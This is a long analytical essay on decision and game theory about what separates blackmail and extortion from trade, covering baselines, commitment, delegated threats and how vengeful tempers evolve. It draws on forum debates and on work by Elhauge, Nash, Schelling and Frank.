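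James Lindgren, a law professor, objected that this explains only the blackmailer who goes looking for secrets. Someone who learns a secret by accident has spent nothing on research, but selling his silence is still blackmail. Ginsburg and Shechtman replied that if the target refuses, an accidental finder has no reason to go to the expense of publishing, unless he wants a reputation he can use against later targets. By asking for money, he has gone into the business of blackmail. The reply works if publishing is expensive and he expects to find more secrets, but it is weaker if he only has to send one anonymous letter.

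The known-refuser test is easier to apply to secrets found by accident, because it doesn't depend on where the secret came from. Approaching the others is extortion if the finder would have kept quiet about a woman he knew would never pay, but not if he is a gossip who would have told everyone anyway. Lindgren made a similar point against the economist Ronald Coase, who had given an argument like theirs. Lindgren argued that damaging information gets around in our society even when nobody can sell silence.

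The newspaper case again raises the question of whose policy varies. Suppose the man would have done his $180 of research for the newspaper anyway. If he knows that his target refuses to pay, her secret is published. If he knows that she pays, she loses $300 and keeps her secret, which she evidently prefers, so he is trading with her by the known-refuser test. Ginsburg and Shechtman would forbid the sale, because a law that allowed it would allow all such sales and make it profitable to do research that nobody would otherwise do. Their argument concerns what the law lets him earn from anyone, whereas the test varies only what he believes about one woman.

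### An agent that cannot respond to incentives

Will Sawin, another participant, objected to MBlume's test that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not a well-defined agent. He asked what it would respond to instead, such as a random number generator or subliminal messages. Nesov asked which of your options counts as "not responding", since you might give away $1,000 by default.

The objection is a good one. A woman who pays every demand without reading it doesn't respond to incentives either, and she is an ideal target for blackmail. MBlume evidently had in mind someone who never pays. The known-refuser test states that policy explicitly, which settles the Countess's case, but in trade there can be several policies to choose from. Suppose a sale would create a gain of 100 for the two sides to divide. The seller demands 90 from a buyer who will accept anything, leaving her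 10. Compared with a buyer known never to buy, who gets nothing, she is trading. But a buyer known to reject anything less than an even split might get 50, and compared with that buyer she is a victim of extortion. "Unwilling to respond" has to mean unwilling to accept some particular range of offers, and the verdict can depend on which range.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, offers a better way out, although he was writing about contracts and constitutional law, not responding to the forum. He keeps the target as she is and asks what would happen if the other side could not make threats. A threat is "contrived" if the threatened action would not have occurred in that case. If it would have occurred anyway, the speaker has given an uncontrived warning. This test doesn't require us to imagine a peculiar kind of target, only that the letter could never have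 been sent, much as Schelling imagined a kidnapper who can't reach the family.

Elhauge points out that what the agent would do after a refusal doesn't settle the matter, because making a threat can change what the threatener wants. Refusal may anger him, or he may now have a reputation to protect, so he carries out something he would never have considered if he had been unable to threaten. The test is what he would have done in that case, and his purpose is at most useful evidence of it. A legislature may have no single purpose, but one can still ask whether it would have cut off a state's funding if it could not have used the cut as a threat.

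This gives sensible verdicts on all three agents. The targeted blackmailer and the indiscriminate threatener do harm only when refused, and without a demand there is nothing to refuse, so their threats are contrived. The unconditional harmer would do the harm anyway. But the test doesn't distinguish between the two threateners. The Countess needs that distinction to decide whether a reputation for refusing would protect her, although a court dealing with an existing demand doesn't need it.

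Asking what someone would do without the ability to threaten also requires choosing when to remove that ability. Elhauge describes a party to a contract who would normally perform it to avoid paying damages. She takes on so much debt that she could no longer pay the damages in full. Breaking the contract is now profitable, and she truthfully announces that she will break it unless she gets better terms. If we remove her ability to threaten on the day of the announcement, she still breaks the contract, so the announcement is a warning. If we remove it before she borrows, she has no reason to take on the debt and performs the contract, so the announcement is a contrived threat. Elhauge chooses the earlier date, which seems right for a court, since the later one would reward her for borrowing. He also holds that his distinction is purely factual, but two people could agree on everything she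 did and would have done, and still classify her announcement differently because they chose different dates.

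## The view that the difference is a choice of baseline or only a name

Elhauge had to choose a date before he could classify the borrower's announcement, and Nesov suspected that the whole category of blackmail is equally unsettled. In 2010 he suggested that the word "blackmail" might work like "rude". It would express disapproval of certain choices, which is useful on the whole, but would not identify any feature of the decision problem itself.

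He began with the baseline, the outcome against which people measure harm and benefit. A blackmailer makes you choose between two options worse than the baseline, while a trader offers you something better than it. The Countess has to choose between −10 and −100 when she would otherwise have had 0. A patient who can either pay 10 for a medicine or suffer an illness as bad for her as losing 100 faces the same choice. But she would have been at −100 without the pharmacist, so she is trading.

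But once the Baron's letter has arrived, the Countess can no longer get the outcome she counts as zero, which is what would have happened if he hadn't written. Her options now have the same payoffs as the patient's, so if she can consult only payoffs, she can't tell that she is the one facing a blackmailer. Refraining from harm looks just like doing good, and Nesov joked about the charitable gift of not blowing up your car. He hypothesized that "blackmail" is how it feels when your mind solves a difficult problem by methods you can't inspect and concludes that you shouldn't cooperate. If so, the advice "never give in to blackmail" doesn't help much, because the hard part is deciding what counts as blackmail.

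One reader answered that the blackmailer could have left you alone. Nesov asked what formally separates that possibility from one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, gives you $1,000, since neither has happened. The reader replied that a firm policy of refusing would have brought about the first but not the second. This is a good reply, but it bases the difference on the target's policy rather than the payoffs, so Nesov could accept it and keep his main point.

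### A tree with a default in it

Armstrong later drew extortion as a game tree in which the baseline is the default outcome. The threatener moves first and either lets the default happen or makes a threat. If he makes a threat, the target surrenders or resists. If she resists, he carries out the threat or backs down.

Armstrong then set conditions on the outcomes. Surrender must be the best outcome for the threatener, or he would have no reason to threaten, and it must be worse for the target than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than either backing down or the default. All this makes a true threat, but Armstrong didn't think a threat was enough for extortion, since people negotiating a trade are always threatening to walk away. For extortion, carrying out the threat must also leave the target worse off than the default.

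The Baron's game meets every condition. If the Countess surrenders, he gains 10, his best outcome, and she loses 10. Exposure would leave both far below their starting point of zero. But nearly all the conditions mention the default, so anyone who disputes the default can also dispute the verdict.

Armstrong observes that in the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union was recklessly violating. To the Soviet Union, the default was that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each side could therefore see the other as pushing it below what it already had. Armstrong adds that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Practically nothing could then count as extortion, because no threat would leave anyone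 worse off than nuclear war would.

A reader suggested choosing the baseline that the parties would eventually agree on anyway, so that they needn't negotiate just to correct a bad starting point. He thought it had been clear in advance that the missiles would not stay in Cuba. Others disagreed, and one of them pointed to Turkey. A deeper problem with the proposal is that what people agree on depends partly on what they can threaten. If a blackmailer were strong enough to always get his way, his victim's payment would become the baseline.

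The same thing happens in Armstrong's less dramatic cases. When a company wants to cut pay, the union says the default is the decent pay the company has always offered, while the managers say the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means lower pay. In another case, one person has water, another has food, and both will die if they don't trade. If the default is that both die, one of them can take nearly everything and still count as a trader, even though neither would have let them both die. Armstrong concludes that having some default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their plans to a default they know about. That seems reasonable for wages, which come up for negotiation every year, but it would have been little use in October 1962, when the quarrel was over which default would prevail.

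Other writers have tried to calculate the default instead of leaving it to convention. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions defining it as what an agent would have done if it were "just maximizing" its own utility. The paper notes that, awkwardly, this definition can technically make a law extortion even when most people have reason to support it. A pure egoist wouldn't help a stranger in an emergency, so a law that punishes him for failing to help threatens to push him below his default. Another participant in the forum discussions proposed solving a modified game in which the players wait so long between moves that later rewards and punishments no longer matter to them. Threats have no force in that game, so its solution could serve as the status quo. But this participant saw no reason in game theory to treat a threat that pushes someone below the status quo differently from any other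 threat.

### The MacGuffin and the letters

In *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013), Stuart Armstrong tried to define blackmail without referring to a default. Under his definition, I blackmail you if I commit to doing X unless you do Y, when X isn't in my interest and you would rather I hadn't made the commitment. This fits a man who will publish his lover's letters unless she pays, but it also fits a man who owns an object he values at £9 and commits to refusing any offer of £10 or less. If he had paid £500 for the object and the buyer valued it at £1,000, his refusal would seem perfectly reasonable, but the structure would be the same. Armstrong said that he couldn't formalise the difference.

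Oscar_Cunningham, replying to him, argued that both cases involve dividing a gain. Suppose the seller hands over the MacGuffin, and the buyer gives him £9 and puts the other £991 on the table. Both are as well off as before, and they have £991 to divide. In the blackmail case, suppose exposure would cost the blackmailer £M and his target £N. He destroys the letters and puts £M on the table, and she puts down £N. Both are as badly off as if the letters had come out, but they have £M + £N to divide.

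In the Baron's game, he and his target would each put down 100. If he destroys the letters and asks for nothing, each takes back 100. If he demands 10, he takes 110 of the 200 and leaves her 90. Cunningham thought the demand feels like blackmail because the equal split is a Schelling point, one that people settle on because it stands out, and asking for more is greedy. A target who always insists on a fair share would refuse without needing a special rule about blackmail.

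But the comparison still depends on the baseline, which is now part of what makes a division fair. Suppose the Baron would lose nothing by publishing the letters, so that the whole 100 to be divided comes from the Countess. If he asks for half, everyone will call him a blackmailer, yet a seller who asks for half of a £100 gain from trade is being quite moderate. The sums are the same, and the obvious division differs only because we think the Countess already had her 100 and the buyer didn't.

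The same cases show how changing the default changes the verdict of Armstrong's tree. Suppose the seller demands £900 for the MacGuffin, a price at which he would gain £891 and the buyer £100. If he backs down, he sells at £504.50, which splits the gains evenly at £495.50 each.

| Armstrong's condition | Default is no sale | Default is a sale at £504.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender is the seller's best outcome | Yes (891) | Yes (891) |
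| Surrender is worse for the buyer than the default | No (100 against 0) | Yes (100 against 495.50) |
| Walking away is worse for the seller than backing down and than the default | No (it is the default) | Yes (0 against 495.50) |
| Walking away is worse for the buyer than the default | No (0 against 0) | Yes (0 against 495.50) |

A buyer who thinks she is entitled to the even split can say that the seller is extorting her, and she will be right by Armstrong's conditions.

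Another reader, wedrifid, went further and suggested that calling something extortion is what the decision to reject an offer in an ultimatum game feels like to the person making it. He said he was about two-thirds serious, and thought the line would inevitably be somewhat arbitrary. Nesov called the suggestion a satisfactory reduction of the concept. In his view, it explained both the refusal and the judgement of fairness by the structure of the game, without a separate idea of a status quo.

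The suggestion seems less satisfactory than wedrifid found it because, as he noted himself, some people give in to what they call extortion. The Countess can pay the Baron and still call him a blackmailer, so the word can't simply express a decision to refuse. People also turn down stingy offers for a used car without feeling extorted. The suggestion does explain why arguments over the word are so often arguments over whether to pay.

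### Nash's threats

The idea that threats and refusals to trade belong in one theory is much older than these discussions. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the mathematician John Nash extended his theory of bargaining to situations where threats can play a role. The players in his model choose the disagreement point, which is bargaining theorists' term for the outcome if talks fail. Each player first picks a threat, then each makes a demand, and if they can't both have what they demand, both must carry out their threats.

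When the players can pay each other in utility, the solution is simple. Let S be the most they can have between them, and let t1 and t2 be what they would get if both carried out their threats. Each gets his disagreement payoff plus half of what they gain by agreeing, so the first player ends up with

t1 + (S − t1 − t2)/2 = (S + t1 − t2)/2.

Only the difference between t1 and t2 matters, so a threat helps to the extent that it hurts the other player more than oneself. Hush money just moves utility from the Countess to the Baron, which makes S zero. If exposure costs each of them 100, the difference is also zero and he gets nothing. If it costs him only 20, he gets (−20 + 100)/2 = 40. (Armstrong's Baron gets his 10 despite the equal losses because he can bind himself to a final demand. Nash's players bargain on equal terms once they have chosen their threats.)

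The MacGuffin fits the same formula. Without a sale, the seller has something worth £9 to him and the buyer has nothing. S is 1,000, so the seller ends up with £504.50. If he also threatens to put a brick through the buyer's window unless they agree, which would cost him £10 and her £100, the disagreement payoffs fall to −1 and −100 and the price rises to £549.50. The formula treats the brick and the refusal to sell alike because, as Nash wrote, the theory depends only on how much the players like or dislike the results of their strategies.

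This is the best support that game theory gives to the view that extortion is only a name. A complete theory of bargaining doesn't need the word, but we can still work out what the brick was worth by comparing the price with and without it, and the difference is £45. Nash's theory doesn't label that sum as extortion, but we can do so without contradicting the theory. The theory also assumes that players will carry out threats even when doing so no longer benefits them. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning to an infinitely repeated game in which the players can make contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

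### Extortion by reward

If someone could extort money without leaving anyone below a baseline, the baseline would lose most of its importance. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, seem to offer an example. Their extortioner threatens to give someone a reward. In one of their games, two players each choose between two moves, with these payoffs (first player, second player):

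| | Second plays Left | Second plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| First plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Without outside interference, the two players play Bottom and Right and get 10 each. An outsider threatens to give the second player 3 whenever she plays Left, unless the first player pays him 2. If the first player refuses, the second player gets 11 from Left and only 10 from Right, so she plays Left and the first player gets 6. Paying leaves the first player with 8, so he pays.

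In a second example, with slightly different payoffs, the outsider offers the reward to the target himself. The target again starts with 10. If he refuses to pay 2, the outsider will give him 3 for playing Top, which makes Top his better move whatever the other player does. The other player sees this and changes her move too, and he ends up with 7, including the reward. He therefore pays the 2 to avoid the reward, since that leaves him with 8.

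No one is punished in either example, but a target who refuses still ends up with less than the 10 he would have had if the outsider had stayed away. This must be true whenever the scheme works, because a target who pays gets his original payoff minus the fee, and he will pay only if refusing would leave him with even less. "Non-coercive" describes only the means, a reward instead of a punishment. Refusing still harms the target as it does in ordinary extortion, and the examples give no reason to think that extortion is possible without that harm.

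The baseline is unusually clear here because Ramírez and colleagues assume that the original game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. An equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player would gain by changing only their own move. They assume a single such equilibrium so that everyone can predict what the players will do, but it also lets everyone agree on what the target had to begin with, which the Americans and the Soviet Union could not do.

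### The landslide

Richard Kennaway, another reader of Armstrong's 2013 post, thought people were making the baseline needlessly mysterious. In his view it is the state of things before the negotiation, which is an objective fact that everyone involved agrees on. A blackmailer intends to take that state away, while a shopkeeper only adds an option to it. Armstrong had already tried to blur the line with two examples. In one, a blackmailer offers to return the letters if you spend an evening talking things over with him. In the other, the owner of a bauble that can save your civilisation from destruction demands at least 99.9 per cent of the civilisation's worth for it. By Kennaway's test the first is extortion and the second is trade, although almost anyone would rather deal with the blackmailer. This counts against the test only if one expects it to measure how badly people behave.

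Armstrong also answered that people rarely agree on the baseline, especially when they have dealt with each other for a long time. He gave Kennaway the case of a builder who has agreed to make someone a car for £100, under a contract that doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. The buyer much prefers black and assumed that the builder would never spend £150 on paint. The builder then threatens to paint the car green unless the buyer pays more. Kennaway found this case easy. He said the builder was breaking the contract, because both sides had reasonably presumed that the car would be black. But no black car existed before the negotiation, so the objective fact Kennaway relied on has become a fact about what the buyer was entitled to expect.

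Using entitlement as the baseline doesn't always give the expected answer either. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) discusses a man who will reveal a celebrity's illegitimate child unless she pays him. People intuitively regard this as a paradigm of criminal blackmail. But he may lawfully sell the information, so she has no right to his silence. Measured from what each is entitled to, he is selling her something she didn't have.

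Nesov raised a different objection to Kennaway. Suppose a landslide is already heading for your uninsured country house when the negotiation starts. The house is still standing, but the landslide will destroy it whatever anyone says. Nesov asked how the landslide is supposed to differ from your opponent's decision algorithm. If the opponent has already decided to harm you unless you pay, that decision is also in place when the negotiation starts.

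The landslide example does refute the idea that the baseline is how things stand before the offer. Suppose a landslide is about to destroy your house, which is worth 100, and a contractor offers to divert it for 30. If you pay, you end up 30 worse off than you were before the offer, but he is not extorting you. The objection doesn't refute Kennaway's other formulation, that a threat makes you worse off than if nobody had made it, whether you yield or refuse. The contractor's offer is not a threat by that test, because without it you would have lost the house.

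So we need a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and there is more than one way to define it. The table adds a case from a parable by Armstrong, in which the Countess owns the left sandal of a winged pair. The Baron finds the right one in a shop and hurries to buy it before she can, so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. For each baseline, the table calls a case "extortion" if a target who pays ends up below the baseline, and "trade" if she ends up above it.

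| Case | Baseline: things as they stood before the offer | Baseline: the seller had never been around | Baseline: the seller could not have charged for relief or resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Baron and the letters | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| The contractor and a natural landslide | Extortion | Trade | Trade |
| The man who enjoys blowing up cars | Extortion | Extortion | Trade |
| The Baron and the sandal | Trade | Extortion | Extortion |

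The letters are the only case that gets the same verdict throughout. Kennaway thought the sandal case was clearly not blackmail, because the Countess had never owned the sandal. He said the Baron was, at worst, cornering the market.

For harm that was coming anyway, the last two columns matter most. One participant in the forum discussions wrote that if someone were going to hit him regardless, he would like to be able to pay a little to be hit less hard. That is a trade if the blow was really coming, as it was with the landslide. Another compared an insurer with a protection racket. An insurer may describe fires vividly, but they happen without him, whereas a racketeer has to burn down some people's property, or at least show that he could, or nobody would pay him. The second participant suggested asking whether you would regret ever having met the other party. You might well regret meeting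 the man who enjoys blowing up cars, even if paying him is well worth the money once you have met him.

An unconditional harmer in the strict sense does not offer to do less harm for a fee, so the choice of baseline doesn't matter in his case. If a harmer does make such an offer, the choice depends on why he was going to do the harm. If he would have done it without any prospect of payment, he resembles the contractor in the last column. If he prepared it so that he could charge for stopping it, he resembles the Baron with his letters, even though the house is in just as much danger.

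### What equal payoffs prove

Suppose two contractors each ask 30 to divert a landslide, and one of them loosened the slope himself. If the landslide has started and both are equally able to stop it, an owner who cares only about what happens to her from now on has the same reason to pay either of them. The payment rule has no term for the baseline. Nesov was right that nobody can tell extortion from trade by the payoffs that remain after the demand.

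But two games can end the same way after starting differently. If the second contractor loosens slopes only above people he expects to pay, an owner known for refusing keeps her house and her money, but her reputation can't prevent a natural landslide. To conclude that "extortion" is only a name, one must also assume that only the remaining payoffs matter, and that doesn't follow from their being identical.

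The dispute may be partly verbal. People can agree about what the Baron did with the sandal and what the Countess would have paid without him, but still disagree about which column of the table to use as the baseline for deciding whether he extorted her. Whether the slope would have held if the contractor had stayed at home, however, is a question of fact, though it may be hard to answer.

None of these baselines distinguishes a targeted blackmailer from an indiscriminate threatener if both make the same demand and will carry out the same threat, because the remaining payoffs are identical. The two differ at the first branch of Armstrong's tree, where a targeted blackmailer leaves a known refuser at the default and an indiscriminate threatener leaves no one there. Nesov's remark that the default is impossible is literally true of the indiscriminate threatener, who will send his letter whatever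 he expects the Countess to do.

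## The view that the distinction collapses when agents can change themselves

In Nesov's example, a landslide is already moving when the negotiation starts, and nothing the owner of the house says can stop it. A person can deliberately put himself in almost the same position by making himself unable to back down or by coming to want the harm. By the time he makes his demand, he has stopped calculating, and pleading with him is pointless. Yet he would never have changed himself if he hadn't expected somebody to pay. A target who distinguishes blackmailers from things that would hurt her anyway may then find that the same agent is both.

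### Coming to want the harm

The argument starts with the Baron's threat, which isn't credible because he would rather stay silent after a refusal. To make it credible, he has to change what he will prefer at that point. Schelling defines a commitment as a change of this sort, in which a player visibly and irreversibly reduces some of his own payoffs. The Baron might deposit 120 with a third party, who keeps it if the Baron stays silent after a refusal. Or, if he could change his own feelings, he might make exposing people who refuse him a pleasure worth 120 to him.

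| The Baron after a refusal | Payoff from exposing her | Payoff from silence |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | −100 | 0 |
| Loses a deposit of 120 if silent | −100 | −120 |
| Enjoys exposing refusers, worth 120 | 20 | 0 |

With either the deposit or the new taste, the Baron prefers exposure by 20, and the Countess will pay if she knows this. The Baron with the deposit is clearly making a threat. The Baron with the new taste behaves the same way, but he only has to report what he would like to do.

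MBlume proposed to identify blackmail by asking what the other side would do to someone who couldn't respond to incentives. MBlume also saw immediately that opponents have an incentive, other things being equal, to make themselves sadistic so that their threats can look like offers. A real sadist, like the car bomber, is a trader under MBlume's test and the known-refuser test, and is giving a warning under Nozick's.

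The taste in the table applies only to people who refuse the Baron. Suppose instead that he comes to enjoy exposure as such, as the car bomber enjoys explosions, and that the pleasure is worth s. He will carry out his threat only if s is more than 100. But if s is that high and the Countess pays in advance, he will keep her money and expose her anyway. She can safely deal with him only by swapping the money for the letters, and he will agree to the swap only if 10 is more than s − 100, which means that s must be below 110. Simple sadism can therefore make his threat credible, but it gives the Countess no assurance that paying in advance will protect her. A taste for hurting only those who refuse has no such upper limit, so vengefulness is much better suited to extortion than cruelty is.

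### Delegates and rocks

People who can't easily choose what they enjoy can still choose whom to employ. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating future payoffs and manipulating risk. The Baron's deposit changes a future payoff. Handing the decision to somebody else reduces his freedom of action, and Schelling gives the use of "thugs and sadists" to collect extortion as a common example. They will carry out a threat that has failed, even when their employer might shrink from doing so or find it profitless. Schelling adds that a business that hands debt collection to an agency also makes itself unavailable to hear the debtors' pleas.

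Schelling shows the advantage in a small game, given below with his payoffs but different labels. The target moves first and the reply comes second. Each cell gives the payoffs to the employer, the target and the delegate, in that order.

| | Target yields | Target resists |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reply | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Soft reply | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

If the employer replies himself, he will be firm if the target yields (5 against 0) and soft if she resists (1 against 0). The target foresees this and resists, which gets her 5 instead of 3 and leaves him with 1. The delegate prefers the firm reply whether she yields or resists. Once the employer has irrevocably handed over the decision, the target gets 3 by yielding and 2 by resisting, so she yields and the employer gets 5. Even if he has to pay the delegate's 2 himself, he keeps 3, which is better than the 1 he would get by replying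 himself.

The delegate's reply doesn't depend on what the target does, and someone who studied only him would correctly conclude that he ignores her. But the employer chose him because of how she would respond to a delegate whose reply she can't change.

A delegate doesn't even need a mind. Readers of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a game in which foresight is a disadvantage, discussed a rock resting on a car's accelerator. The rock will beat any intelligent driver at Chicken, in which two cars drive at each other and the driver who swerves loses. One reader objected that a rock can't win anything because it doesn't want anything. Another replied that you will observe the same thing whether you model the rock as having no preferences or as having any preferences at all but no ability to act on them.

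In the post's starting game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human who knows that her opponent can predict her perfectly writes 9. The opponent foresees this and writes 1. One reader asked why the opponent doesn't just turn itself into a program that always writes 9. It could, but if it met a human who had already settled on 9, both would get nothing. Another reader said that making yourself dumber to get the rock's advantage has the same problems as any other attempt at commitment. It works only if the other player finds out in time and hasn't already done the same thing.

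The argument affects some distinctions between harmful agents more than others. A Baron who has bound himself to expose anyone who refuses is a targeted blackmailer with a credible threat. He can still choose whom to write to, so a Countess known for refusing may never hear from him. To become an indiscriminate threatener, he must also bind himself to send the letters whoever the recipients are, and he then loses 100 for every determined refuser. This can only be worth doing if some countesses would refuse a blackmailer who chose his victims but pay one who didn't. If such countesses exist, a calculating Baron has a reason to stop choosing his victims as a way of exploiting them.

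### Anger as a guarantor of threats

Natural selection could have given people a taste for revenge without anybody choosing it. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank offered a theory of this kind, Hirshleifer first in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Frank developing it in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the idea back to Schelling. A house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer may get a better price than a calm one, because buyers believe he would sooner lose the sale than give in. Frank argued that evolution shaped passions such as rage to bind people in this way. Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997) also looks for Darwinian reasons why people seek revenge and have emotions they can't control.

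Reed and DeScioli point out that people often don't know what their emotions are for. Disgust kept people away from germs long before anyone knew that germs existed. Similarly, an angry man may want only to hurt whoever insulted him, with no thought of changing what others do, yet he may have inherited his temper because other people gave way to his ancestors. This is awkward for the view that whether something is a threat depends on the agent's purpose.

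Reed and DeScioli also describe an experiment testing whether anger makes threats more believable. Participants played an ultimatum game online for one dollar. Before making an offer, they received a written demand and a short video of the responder, who was really an actress with an angry or a neutral expression. When she demanded 70 per cent of the money, which is hard to take seriously, people offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded half, which responders often insist on anyway, her expression made no difference. An angry face therefore seems to help only when the demand is not credible on its own, as the theory predicts.

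This is evidence about what people believe when they see an angry face, but it doesn't show that anger binds the person who feels it. One dollar also gives people little reason to be angry. *Credible Threats* (2025) offers a more general theory in which stated threats interact with beliefs and emotions, and can have dramatic effects where standard analyses predict none.

### When nobody can see the temper

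A taste for revenge helps a person only if others know about it. Suppose some barons are hot-tempered, like the one in the first table who enjoys exposing refusers, and the rest are calm. All of them ask for 10, but a calm baron does nothing if a countess refuses. The table counts only material payoffs, not the pleasure of revenge, because on this theory material success determines which temper spreads.

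| What the countesses can see | Their best reply | Hot-tempered baron | Calm baron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each baron's temper | Pay only the hot-tempered | 10 | 0 |
| Only that fewer than 10% are hot-tempered | Refuse everyone | −100 | 0 |
| Only that more than 10% are hot-tempered | Pay everyone | 10 | 10 |

The 10 per cent comes from the payment rule. If the countesses can see tempers, the hot-tempered barons do better, so hot tempers spread. If they can't, a hot temper is ruinous while it is rare. Once it is common, it gives no advantage, because the calm barons are paid the same amount.

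Now suppose that 2 countesses in 100 refuse to pay regardless of what they see. In the last row, a hot-tempered baron averages 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, while a calm one averages 9.8. Hot tempers therefore become less common, and once they fall to 10 per cent, the countesses have no reason to keep paying. If tempers are visible, hot-tempered barons still do much better at the same refusal rate, averaging 7.8 while calm ones get nothing.

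Economists have studied this contrast more generally, using an approach pioneered by Güth and Yaari (1992) in which preferences guide what people do and the material results decide which preferences survive. When people meet at random and know each other's preferences, selection usually favours something other than material self-interest. When preferences are private, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that selection leads back to self-interest, in the sense that any stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. The last row of the table meets that condition as long as nobody ever refuses, because the hot-tempered barons never have to act on their tempers. Hidden vengefulness could therefore survive for a while in a world where everybody pays, though vengeful people would gain no more from it than calm people would.

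Samuelson (2001) argued that such theories should explain whether people can see each other's preferences instead of assuming it. In the first row of the table, a calm baron who learned to look furious would gain 10. The actress in the experiment pretended to be furious for a researcher, and people raised their offers. Unless real anger is hard to fake, visible tempers will soon stop being informative. It also follows that a vengeful streak nobody can detect in advance is probably due less to people's willingness to yield than a conspicuous temper is, and more to some other cause.

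### Selection without anybody intending it

The photographers who sell adulterous couples their own pictures show that selection can produce something like a blackmailer quickly and without inheritance. Suppose a hundred photographers choose at random where to stand. Each needs to earn 100 a day to stay in business and makes 90 from pictures of the street. Five happen to stand near hotels where couples meet in secret, and each of the five makes another 20 a day from couples who pay to keep their pictures private. Those five earn 110 a day, and a year later they are the only ones still working.

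None of the five moved to find couples, and each can honestly say that he photographs the street and charges a reasonable fee for giving up a picture. Yet every photographer still in business is standing where he can embarrass a couple leaving a hotel. If couples never paid, these five would have earned only 90 and gone out of business like the rest.

A sixth photographer might instead have moved to the hotel because he had heard about the couples. He stands in the same place, takes the same pictures and asks the same price as the other five. His intention was different, but all six are there because couples pay. Someone who thinks purpose is fundamental will say that the first five are not blackmailers, while someone who thinks dependence on the targets' policy is fundamental will find it hard to treat the sixth differently.

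### The reply that origin restores the line

In a later forum debate about a post that recommended giving in to threats only with a carefully chosen probability, one participant argued that you swerve if a boulder rolls towards your car, and would also swerve for an animal too stupid to guess what you were thinking. Other agents therefore have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. The post's author replied that whether to swerve depends on where the boulder came from. You swerve for a natural boulder, but not for an agent who became a boulder because he expected people to swerve, whether or not he was thinking of you in particular. You also pay your rent, unless someone has altered the landlord to make him want the flat back.

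An early reader of the Baron's story had proposed a similar exception, that the Countess should be open to blackmail only by irrational blackmailers whom nobody had deliberately made irrational. MBlume, on reconsidering sadists, thought that they wouldn't have changed themselves unless they had expected their target to respond to incentives.

This reply is a good answer to the self-made sadist. Before he changed himself, he would have left a known refuser alone, so his new taste is part of a plan to make people pay. The reply in effect applies the known-refuser test at an earlier date, much as Elhauge chose the earlier date for the borrower.

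Origin isn't enough by itself, however. A baker would also never have opened his shop if he had known that everyone would refuse to pay, but he isn't extorting his customers, because they are better off for having him there. To exclude him, we have to add that the target would have been better off if the agent had never existed. That is one of the baselines on which people disagreed about the sandal, so anyone who relies on origin also has to defend a baseline.

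### Inherited tempers, dead employers and mixed causes

Suppose a Baron was born with his temper. Nobody deliberately made him vengeful, so under the early reader's exception he is like a natural boulder. But if Frank is right, he has the temper because people yielded to his ancestors, so under the broader version of the reply he is like a boulder that exists because others swerve. The broader version seems to fit the reason for caring about origin, since yielding can produce more such tempers whether or not anybody plans it. It also changes whose policy matters, because nothing this Countess has done, or was expected to do, affected the Baron's birth. Only the habits of many people over many generations could have made him calmer.

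Suppose instead the Baron gives the letters to a solicitor, with irrevocable instructions to publish them unless the Countess pays 10 a year into the Baron's account. The Baron then dies without heirs, and the money piles up unclaimed. In the same forum debate, another participant suggested asking whether some agent stands to benefit if you yield. If somebody sends you a rock and collects the money afterwards, you are dealing with the sender. By that test, the Countess was dealing with a blackmailer until the Baron died. Since then, nobody has stood to benefit from her payments, so the threat has been more like a natural hazard.

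That seems to misdescribe the arrangement. The solicitor still has those instructions because the Baron expected the Countess to pay, and his death didn't change that. The participant's question is better for finding out whether anyone is left to learn from her refusal. But the historical test becomes harder to apply if the instructions cover every later holder of her title. Her granddaughter would then receive the same letter, though the Baron knew nothing about her and would have given the same instructions whatever she was like. The granddaughter could call it a threat against countesses in general, but not one that exists because anyone expected *her* to yield.

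Mixed causes are the hardest to deal with, and probably the most common. Suppose a hot temper loses its owner 6 a year in fights, saves him 5 by frightening off thieves, and brings in 3 from people who yield to his demands, for a net gain of 2. If nobody yielded, he would lose 1, and if there were no thieves, he would lose 3. Tempers like his would tend to die out in either case, so extortion and defence are both necessary to explain the temper. If it saved him 7 from thieves instead of 5, he would gain 1 even if nobody yielded, and hot tempers would survive without extortion. Yielding would still raise his gain to 4, so it might make such tempers fiercer or more common.

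The fraction (e1 − e0)/e1 measures how much an agent's existence depends on people giving in, where e1 is the chance that such an agent exists when people generally pay and e0 is the chance when they generally refuse. It is zero for a natural boulder and one for a Baron who acquired his taste only to get the money. If 30 men in 100 would have hot tempers where people pay, and 20 in 100 where they refuse, the fraction is one third.

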